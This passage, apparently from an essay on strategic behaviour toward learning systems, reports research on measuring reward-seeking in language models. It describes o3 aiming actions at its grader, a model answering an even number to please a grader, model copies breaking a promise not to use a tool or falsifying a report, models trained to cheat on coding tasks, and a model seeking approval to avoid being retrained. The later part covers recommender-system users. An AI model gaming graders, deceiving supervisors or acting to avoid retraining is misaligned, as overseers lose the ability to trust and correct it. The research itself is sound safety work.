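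The researchers avoided simply stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, although some models do respond to that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a model asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray note showing that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. But other models treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with users or the developer, in one case because the model thought the real graders would reward this. An answer given after such a statement may therefore show what the model thinks the tester is looking for.

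The researchers applied their method to o3 at four stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law grew as training went on. The gaps between those other three changed much less. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The researchers also checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the increase.

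The next tests measured honesty instead of style. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
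|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers compare most of their results in terms of odds because percentages have little room to move near 0% or 100%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by roughly 2 in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late version. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Someone who had watched only the copy of the late version that kept its promise 91% of the time might have concluded that the late version valued honesty.

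To test whether the method identifies the right party, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct party for all three. On three other tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training. They also tested two models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, whose training had taught them to cheat on coding tasks. For one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

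A large gap is better evidence than a small one, because a small gap may only mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs. Because the method compares parties in pairs, it can also miss a motive that nobody thought to include. The evidence about training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader, but not how common this is or whether it persists after safety training.

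### How patient and how well informed?

How long a learner must wait to make honesty worthwhile depends on how patient the agent is, but none of these studies estimates the agent's discount factor, γ. The music listeners expected their recommendations at the end of the same study, and the TikTok users explained whether they think ahead but not how far. Researchers could estimate γ with a simple extension of the music experiment, promising some people recommendations today and others recommendations in a month. The drop in extra ratings from the first group to the second would show how heavily people discount the wait.

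The contrastive method does not show whether an AI model is looking ahead. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval now so that its developers don't retrain it later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both follow the grader. Only the second kind is manipulating the developer in the theory's sense and would have less reason to do so if the developer waited before acting on its answers.

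The studies also don't measure how well agents know the learning rule. In the music experiment and the AI tests, the researchers gave the agents their beliefs about the rule. In the TikTok survey, people reported their own theories. When asked what they would watch to see more sport, most chose a video of beard trimming over one of a song in a historic venue, and a video about weight loss over one about dog training. More than half of respondents based such choices on which videos they associated with men or women. Nobody checked whether TikTok's algorithm makes the same associations.

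Users may also be wrong about how long their influence lasts. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), computer scientists at Northwestern University found that unwanted videos gradually return to a user's feed unless the user keeps giving feedback such as "not interested."

People's beliefs about how a learner will respond affect both what they should do and what the learner can infer. Suppose a woman's music service keeps playing her favourite singer when she would prefer calm music, which is worth 1 to her. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, if she thinks one refusal will correct the service for good, she refuses whenever the singer is worth less than 0.9 to her. If she knows the correction lasts for only four songs, she refuses only when the singer is worth less than about 0.76. If she values the singer at 0.85, she therefore refuses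 only under the first belief. A learner that wrongly assumes she knows about the four-song limit will then underestimate how much she likes the singer, even if it uses the correct γ.
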